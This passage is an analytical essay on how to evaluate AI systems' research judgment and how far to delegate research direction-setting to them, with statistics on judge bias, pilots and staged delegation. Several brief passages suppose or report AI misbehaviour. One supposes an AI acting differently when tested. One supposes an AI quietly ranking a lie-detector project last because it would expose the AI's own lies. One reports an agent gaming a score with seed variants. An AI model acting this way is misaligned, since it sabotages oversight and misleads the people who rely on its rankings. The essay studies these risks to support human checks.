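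A benchmark that scores AI models by their agreement with researchers has the same weakness. A model could do well on it by learning what safety researchers tend to believe, including their mistaken beliefs. Such a model would still save researchers time, but its score would not show that it could correct them.

### Judging with the ending in view

Panels can also look back once some results are in. Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 how much knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. His participants read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the ending gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. Groups given a different ending also raised their estimates for that ending. Asking people to answer as though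 they didn't know the ending did not remove the effect.

This is hindsight bias, an error about how likely something was. It differs from the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, which affects judgments of how good a decision was. If the lie detector failed, an expert who reviews the safety team's record may make both errors, thinking the failure was predictable and also marking the team down for bad luck.

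In the study of 129 detours described earlier, Anthropic used a judge that had seen how each session ended. The judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

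The second result suggests that the judge did not simply favour text written by AI. It also shows how much the score depends on which moments the evaluator picks. If a share w of all moments are weak ones for the researcher, and the two rates apply to the same model, its overall win rate is

64% × w + 20% × (1 − w)

This exceeds 50% only if w is more than about 68%. With 129 moments, the 64% could plausibly be as low as 55%, which would raise the threshold to about 86%, or as high as 72%, which would lower it to about 58%. Anthropic does not report how common weak moments are, and presumably its researchers take a reasonable next step much of the time. A count of wins also ignores their size, since avoiding one week-long detour could outweigh losing several small comparisons.

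Because nobody ran the models' steps, the judge compared a real detour, including everything that went wrong in it, with a hypothetical step in which nothing had gone wrong yet. The judge also had the researcher's eventual findings, so a suggestion pointing toward them would look good even if it was a lucky guess. On the strong moments, the judge had evidence that the researcher's step had worked, which may have made the models' suggestions look worse than they were. Seeing the outcome may therefore have moved both rates further from 50%.

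Anthropic could check the judge's accuracy more easily than most evaluators can, because the sessions took place on computers. Engineers could restore some of them to the moment of choice, run the model's step, and see how often the judge had been right.

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests models and people on 248 cases from 26 projects in which AI agents ran experiments for weeks or months under the supervision of senior researchers. Each case contains an agent's plan and the different plan that followed when a senior researcher stepped in. A model with access to the whole project history wrote up the corrected plan, which serves as the reference answer. The models and people taking the test saw only the project record from before the correction.

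In one case, a small language model had scored zero on three groups of coding problems, and the agent wanted to try a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small model and asked for tasks that suited it. An audit then found that the scoring program had never extracted the model's answers, a fault that would also have affected a larger model. Here the later evidence does show that the agent's plan was worse, although nobody ran it.

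Researchers new to the projects chose the corrected plan 73.4% of the time, and no model did so more than 63.5% of the time. At medium reasoning effort, four of the five models chose the agent's original plan more often than the correction, and all five did worse with the project record than with only the two plans. In the coding case, the record included an incorrect note that earlier checks had ruled out a scoring fault. A judge who reads the chooser's reasons can adopt the chooser's mistakes, so an evaluator should ask experts for a first verdict before showing them those reasons.

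These scores do not describe research decisions in general. Sun and colleagues kept cases on which models gave varying answers and left out corrections that they could not link to an error, so the human is nearly always right in their cases. Anthropic's 129 cases have the opposite bias, with the human nearly always wrong. Neither set can show who makes better decisions in ordinary research. To find that out, an evaluator should sample moments at random before anyone looks at how they turned out.

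### Testing the judges

An evaluator can't remove hindsight from people who already know what happened, but can design the exercise so that fewer of them know and so that their errors become visible:

1. Describe every option using only documents from before the choice, and in the same format.
2. Mix in other directions whose results the evaluator knows and the judges probably don't.
3. Have each judge estimate every direction's chance of success alone.
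4. Let the judges discuss and revise their estimates, and keep both versions.
5. Compare their estimates for the known directions with the real results.
6. Reveal any relevant later evidence and ask for a second estimate, which the evaluator reports separately.

Hiding the outcome is hard. Every expert on machine learning knows that neural networks succeeded, so hindsight would affect a panel's verdict on a funder who rejected them in 1990. Language models have the same problem with anything in their training data. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) instructs one model judge not to infer a source paper's outcome, citations or reception. Such an instruction may help, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. It is safer to ask a model about directions whose results came out after its training ended.

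Using several judges reduces errors that they make independently. If k judges have errors of the same typical size and any two judges' errors have correlation c, the typical error of their average is smaller by a factor of

√(c + (1 − c)/k)

With five judges, the error falls by 55% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 8% if the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Five copies of the same model are likely to be closer to the 0.8 case, so adding one judge of a different kind may help more than adding many copies.

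Doctors have collected expert guesses of this kind on a large scale. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* covers 2,497 patients who had survived a cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital. For 1,429 of them, nobody could observe whether they would have recovered, usually because doctors had withdrawn life support or another condition had intervened. Three to five experts read an anonymous summary of each of these cases and chose one of seven ranges for the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

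The study treats these guesses as evidence of what experts believe and keeps them separate from the real outcomes. It scores prediction models on the patients with known outcomes, using measures such as the Brier score, and separately reports how closely the models match the experts on the other patients. Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities for the others. Pushing a model closer to the experts' guesses generally made it less accurate on the patients with known outcomes, which a single combined score would have hidden.

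An evaluator of research choices should also keep the two scores separate. Counting every untaken direction as a failure would be even worse than combining them. The clinical study warns that models trained on such labels mostly learn when doctors stopped treatment. Similarly, a model trained that way on research proposals would learn what the committee tends to reject.

Known directions also let the evaluator correct the panel's estimates. Suppose a funder wants to know how many of 100 rejected proposals would have worked. Its judges also review 100 directions with known results, 40 of which succeeded. They say "would work" about 30 of the 40 successes (75%) and 15 of the 60 failures (25%). They then say the same about 40 of the 100 rejected proposals. If b is the true success rate among the rejected proposals, we would expect

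40% = 75% × b + 25% × (1 − b)

which gives b = 30%, so the panel was too optimistic by 10 proposals.

Allowing for chance in all three percentages, a 95% confidence interval for b runs from roughly 5% to 55%. That is a real improvement on knowing only that b lies between 0% and 100%, but the range is still 50 points wide, even with 100 known directions, which is more than most evaluators could find.

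The correction also assumes that the judges are as accurate about rejected proposals as about known directions. Somebody thought each known direction was worth pursuing, so a panel could judge those well but misjudge the unusual proposals that every funder turns down. The best proposals for testing a panel are therefore rejected ones that a funder has picked at random and run. Even a dozen would show whether the panel's judgments of such proposals are badly wrong.

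## Deciding how much direction-setting to hand to an AI

An organisation can hand over its research choices gradually. Anthropic describes how its employees take on broader decisions as they gain experience. A newcomer might fix a broken export button, a more experienced engineer might find out why the network slows down, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. In June 2026, Claude could work out for itself how to reach a goal, but people still supplied the goals.

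Some experiments leave more of the choice to AI systems. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes one in which 936 agents worked for twelve weeks. People set broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents chose the problems in every run. People set only the scope, which in several runs was a field and the interests of a named researcher. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that agents compete for computing time through calls, review and grants, while a person governs by deciding how to allocate that time.

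How far the safety team should go depends on how well an AI system chooses and on what its mistakes would cost.

### One test built from several methods

Suppose the team is considering letting an AI system choose its smaller projects. It collects 60 choice points from its own work, with four options at each, and the evaluator then does the following:

1. Have the AI system and the team rank the four options separately and give each a probability of success.
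2. Have a neutral executor run a pilot of all 240 options.
3. Draw 12 of the 60 choice points at random. At each one, run the AI system's first choice in full, along with one of the three options it rejected, also drawn at random.
4. Ask judges who haven't seen the rankings which of the two projects did better.

Almost all of the cost would be in the full projects. The pilots would cost about $735 at the rate in Kanke's test. The 24 full projects would take about 2,470 hours if each needed 103 hours, the average in the execution study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang.

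The pilots give a reasonably precise score. If the AI system's first choice does best in the pilots at 27 of the 60 points, it scores 45%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 33% to 58%. Picking at random would score 25%. The evaluator can also score the team's rankings on the same pilots.

The full projects give a much rougher estimate. Suppose the AI system's pick wins 9 of the 12 comparisons. The 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 47% to 91%, and a coin flip would do at least as well 7% of the time. Ten wins would rule out a true win rate of 50%, but a chooser with a true win rate of 75% gets ten or more only 39% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a chooser, the evaluator needs about 30 comparisons, which require 60 full projects and 6,200 hours.

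The evaluator can also use the pilots to check whether the 12 comparisons were unusually easy. Suppose the AI system's first choices beat the rejected options in 70% of all the pilot comparisons, but in 10 of the 12 pairs that the draw selected (83%). The doubly robust method described earlier then corrects the estimate to

70% + (75% − 83%) = 62%

This correction is right on average even if the pilots are poor guides to full results. It makes the estimate more precise only if the pilots and full results nearly always agree.

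### What would nine wins out of twelve justify?

Given this result, the team could reasonably ask the AI system for a ranking before each planning meeting. The team could also let the system choose experiments that cost a few dollars, mainly because the pilots went well. The team should not let the system set next year's agenda.

The AI system had to beat only a random rejected option, which is a low standard. To find out whether it chooses better than the team, the evaluator would have to run the system's first choice and the team's wherever they differ. The full projects were also far smaller than the lie detector project, which takes 18 person-months. Because the system was given its four options, the test didn't measure whether it would generate good options itself or detect when all four were poor.

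Twelve picks also reveal little about rare disasters. If a share x of the system's picks led to one, the chance of seeing none in twelve would be

(1 − x)¹²

If each pick independently has probability x of being a disaster, the chance of twelve picks without one is (1 − x)^12, which falls below 5% only when x is above 22%. Twelve picks without a disaster are therefore compatible with an average rate of one disaster in five picks.

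### Delegating in stages

The team can decide which choices to check by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a person-month costs $15,000, so a day costs about $750 and the lie detector costs $270,000. Spending a day reviewing the decision to build the detector pays for itself if the review lowers the chance of wasting the whole project by 0.3 percentage points. Reviewing a $3 experiment for ten minutes costs about $16, so it is cheaper to let the AI system go ahead and sometimes be wrong.

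The team could then delegate in stages:

| The AI system chooses | Cost of a bad choice | People still | Evidence to ask for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it ranks the options | Some reading time | Make every choice | None |
| The next experiment in a project | Hours and a few dollars | Set the goal and the spending limit | Pilots at about 60 choice points |
| Projects lasting a few weeks | Thousands of dollars | Set the budget and stop projects that go wrong | Enough full runs to rule out luck, and a comparison with the team's own picks |
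| Directions for the year | Person-years, plus the directions not taken | Make the decision, with the system's advice | Results from many full-length directions |

The table is based on the assumption that a bad choice wastes only time and money, but some choices that take little of either can't be undone. For example, nobody can withdraw a way to evade a safety monitor once it is published. Giving agents permission to install software and run code is also a security decision, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, which recommends a dedicated machine and limited credentials. People should make the irreversible choices themselves at every stage, regardless of how much time or money is involved.

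From the second stage on, the team should spend some of the budget on a random sample of the options the AI system rejected. Without these runs, the system's record will have selective labels, meaning outcomes only for the options it chose, and the team will have no way to tell when to take decisions back from the system.

### When every chooser rejects the same options

Several methods in earlier sections rely on choosers disagreeing, because an option that one chooser rejects may then be tried by another. Suppose ten funders each accept 30% of the same 1,000 proposals. If they chose independently, all ten would reject a given proposal with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, and about 28 proposals would go untried. If all ten followed the same AI system's ranking, 700 proposals would go untried. If eight followed it and two chose independently, the number would be 343. Human funders already agree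 to some extent, so the number without the AI system would be above 28.

If all the funders follow one AI system, an evaluator can't find other groups that tried the rejected options, or compare strict choosers with lenient ones. If ten funders make identical picks, the worst-case bounds are the same as they would be for one funder.

Evidence that AI systems produce similar ideas is now fairly strong. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a study in which ChatGPT made people's individual stories more creative but less diverse as a group. In the largest study of research ideas, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), Tang and Yang had five agent systems and five language models write 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Each idea started from five related papers, and every system was told to be novel.

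Tang and Yang converted each idea into numbers that represent its meaning (an embedding) and measured how far apart the ideas in each area were. The average distance was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. AI ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers than later human papers did. Only 10.5% of the AI ideas included a research question that wasn't in those starting papers, although 90.4% used a method that wasn't.

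These comparisons probably exaggerate the gap. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to fall between them, while the human baseline for spread was the individual papers. The later human papers only had to cite one of the five, so some may have been on quite different topics.

More elaborate agent systems made little difference. One prompted its agents to write something "unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were the furthest from the starting papers but also the most similar to one another, so telling every agent to be original may just lead them all to similar new ideas.

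GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range of ideas of the five models, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily offer a wider range. But papers close in meaning to its ideas were cited about as often as the later human papers. Citations of neighbouring papers are a weak guide to an idea's value, and when Tang and Yang tested this on human papers, the correlation was 0.155. Still, the result is consistent with a model that produces respectable individual ideas but would leave much of a field unexplored if everyone used it.

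In the experiment with 936 agents, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of human papers, according to Times Higher Education. Without human direction, the agents mostly worked on small open-weight models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. The set-up may partly explain this. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models and that most experiments used language models with at most 14 billion parameters. The agents did score higher than people on experimental rigour.

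Agents can also agree because they are right. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents improving a language model all built on the same public collection of reasoning examples within the first hour. They later tried alternatives, which scored lower, and dropped them. Those trials are some evidence that the early choice was good, although by then the agents had spent longer refining the recipe built on it than they spent on the alternatives.

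### Spreading the choices out

One remedy is to use different models. The system in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) runs six agents from three companies' model families and isolates each new agent from the others at first. Tang and Yang's data suggest that mixing models helps only a little. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap between AI ideas and human papers.

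Another option is to tailor ideas to the people who will pursue them. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) generated one direction for each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI and still found repeated ideas. It warns against simply making the ideas as different as possible, because a direction also has to suit the researcher who receives it.

A random draw has had a larger effect. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment in which Averroes Labs had 120 AI agents each pick an AI safety project. Their choices overlapped as much as if they had picked at random from about 60 projects. With a weighted draw, the equivalent number was about 890. At random, 120 agents would cover about 52 different projects from a pool of 60 and about 112 from a pool of 890.

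In the draw, an agent divides its field into 5 to 10 options and weights each by how much promising work it contains. It then picks one with a real random number generator and repeats the process with narrower options until it reaches a single project. When agents listed options but then took their favourite, their choices were not clearly more spread out than those of agents with no help.

Fantl could not measure how much the draw lowers project quality. A small example shows that the draw could help or hurt overall. Suppose four projects have success chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the draw picks each project with those same probabilities. A lone agent would succeed 40% of the time with its favourite and 30% of the time with the draw. But if ten agents all pursue the favourite, and repeating a project never changes its result, they produce 0.4 successes on average. With the draw,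 they average about 0.93 different successes. Someone who could assign each agent a different project would average 1.0 with just four agents, so the draw is most useful when agents can't see what others are doing.

The draw also helps with scoring, because it gives every option a known propensity, or probability of being chosen. If the sabotage tests have a weight of 0.3 in the first draw and 0.2 in the second, their propensity is 6%. An evaluator who keeps the weights can use that figure for inverse propensity weighting.

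Agents won't necessarily use the draw. Fantl tested about 50 versions of a letter recommending it on some 5,300 agents that were searching for a research direction. Changing only the title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the method from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Agents doing a literature review rarely found the letter. The title's effect suggests a risk for anyone delegating research choices, since other web pages could steer many agents towards worse directions just as easily. An evaluator should check whether an AI system's rankings change with what it happens to read.

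### High scores without good judgment

An AI system could do well on the test of 60 choice points and still be a poor chooser, because counting wins favours predictable options. Suppose the system's pick always produces a result worth 1, and the option it rejects has a 10% chance of producing one worth 20. The pick wins 90% of the comparisons, although the rejected option is worth twice as much on average. The evaluator should report the average value as well as the wins, and remember that a set of twelve comparisons will often not include the rare large success.

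The AI system has also been told that every option will get a pilot, so its ranking doesn't affect which options are tried. It might put ambitious options first in the test and safe ones first when only its top choice will run. To check, the evaluator could add 30 choice points at which only the first choice gets a pilot, and tell the system so, at a cost of about $90. If the system puts an ambitious option first at 36 of the original 60 points but at only 9 of the new 30, the gap is 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 51. The original test would then have measured a habit of favoring ambitious options that the system doesn't have in real work.

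Some agents optimize the score itself. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which Claude had 20 submissions to reduce its error on unseen images. Its last 13 were variations of one algorithm with different random seeds, chosen by their error on a validation set. The best of 13 equally good attempts will on average be about 1.7 standard deviations above their mean, so the apparent improvement can be entirely luck. Testing on fresh data would expose this, as would counting repeated runs of one idea as a single choice.

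If the answer key comes from people, a model can learn their habits instead of their reasons. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' preferences before testing them on new pairs of proposals. The models often used simple rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher liked. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

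An average score can also hide a bias about one important kind of option. An AI system might rank options sensibly at 59 choice points and put work on a lie detector last at the sixtieth, because a working detector would expose the system's own lies. Nobody would notice this from the average. The team can separately check the choices that affect how closely people can monitor the system, but there will probably be too few to show a bias reliably, so the team should keep making those choices itself.

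### Will the problem shrink?

Anthropic argues that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, although it still takes computing power. Easier execution reduces the missing-outcome problem, because each extra option tried means one fewer missing outcome. If the safety team could pursue nine of its ten proposals instead of three, the worst-case range for the base rate would shrink from 70 percentage points to 10.

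But agents also make it easier to propose directions. If agents propose 100 directions and the team can run 30, 70% still go untried. Adding more agents may also not be enough to finish the hard ones. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that parallel agents are good for solving many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems often diminish very quickly. Making directions easier to run therefore helps most with the small ones.

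Anthropic also suggests that AI systems may lack research taste only for a time, as they once lacked the ability to explain why a joke is funny. The rise from 51% to 64% on its researchers' detours and the recent gains on *TasteVal* fit this suggestion, but both concern choices within a problem that people had set. On the safety proposals in *TASTE*, the best model's performance was barely distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic acknowledges that more computing and data may not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

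If taste does keep improving, evaluations will go out of date quickly. Two engineers would need nine months to build the lie detector, and by then the team would probably be using a different model from the one that recommended it. Pilots and 100-hour projects are less realistic, but the team can use them to grade a model before replacing it.

Organisations will also face pressure to delegate direction-setting before they have evidence of how well AI systems do it. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If the share is 5% and AI systems did everything else instantly, research could go at most 20 times faster while people still did that 5%. An organisation that falls behind a competitor may find this a strong argument for delegating, but it doesn't show whether the AI system chooses well.

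Safety research has the further difficulty that many of its questions have no crisp metric for progress, as Baig and colleagues point out, citing Bowkis et al. (2026). For example, researchers who forecast the risks of future AI systems have no correct answers to compare their forecasts with. Automated safety research has mostly succeeded on questions where progress is easier to measure. Anthropic chose to study failures such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks partly because public benchmarks for them already exist.

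Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes empirical work from conceptual work. Experiments can check much of the empirical work, but conceptual work, such as deciding which threats matter or whether a safety argument holds, depends more on people's assessment of the reasoning. Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the empirical work, and thinks that automating it could then help with the conceptual work.

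The safety team faces both kinds of question. It can find out by the end of 2027 whether the lie detector catches 80% of lies. But a two-week pilot can't show whether lie detection deserved the effort more than a theory of why models deceive, because that depends on how models much more capable than today's behave. An AI system's good record on the first kind of question is only weak evidence about its judgment on the second. For now the main check on that judgment is expert opinion, and safety researchers often disagree about which proposals are better.
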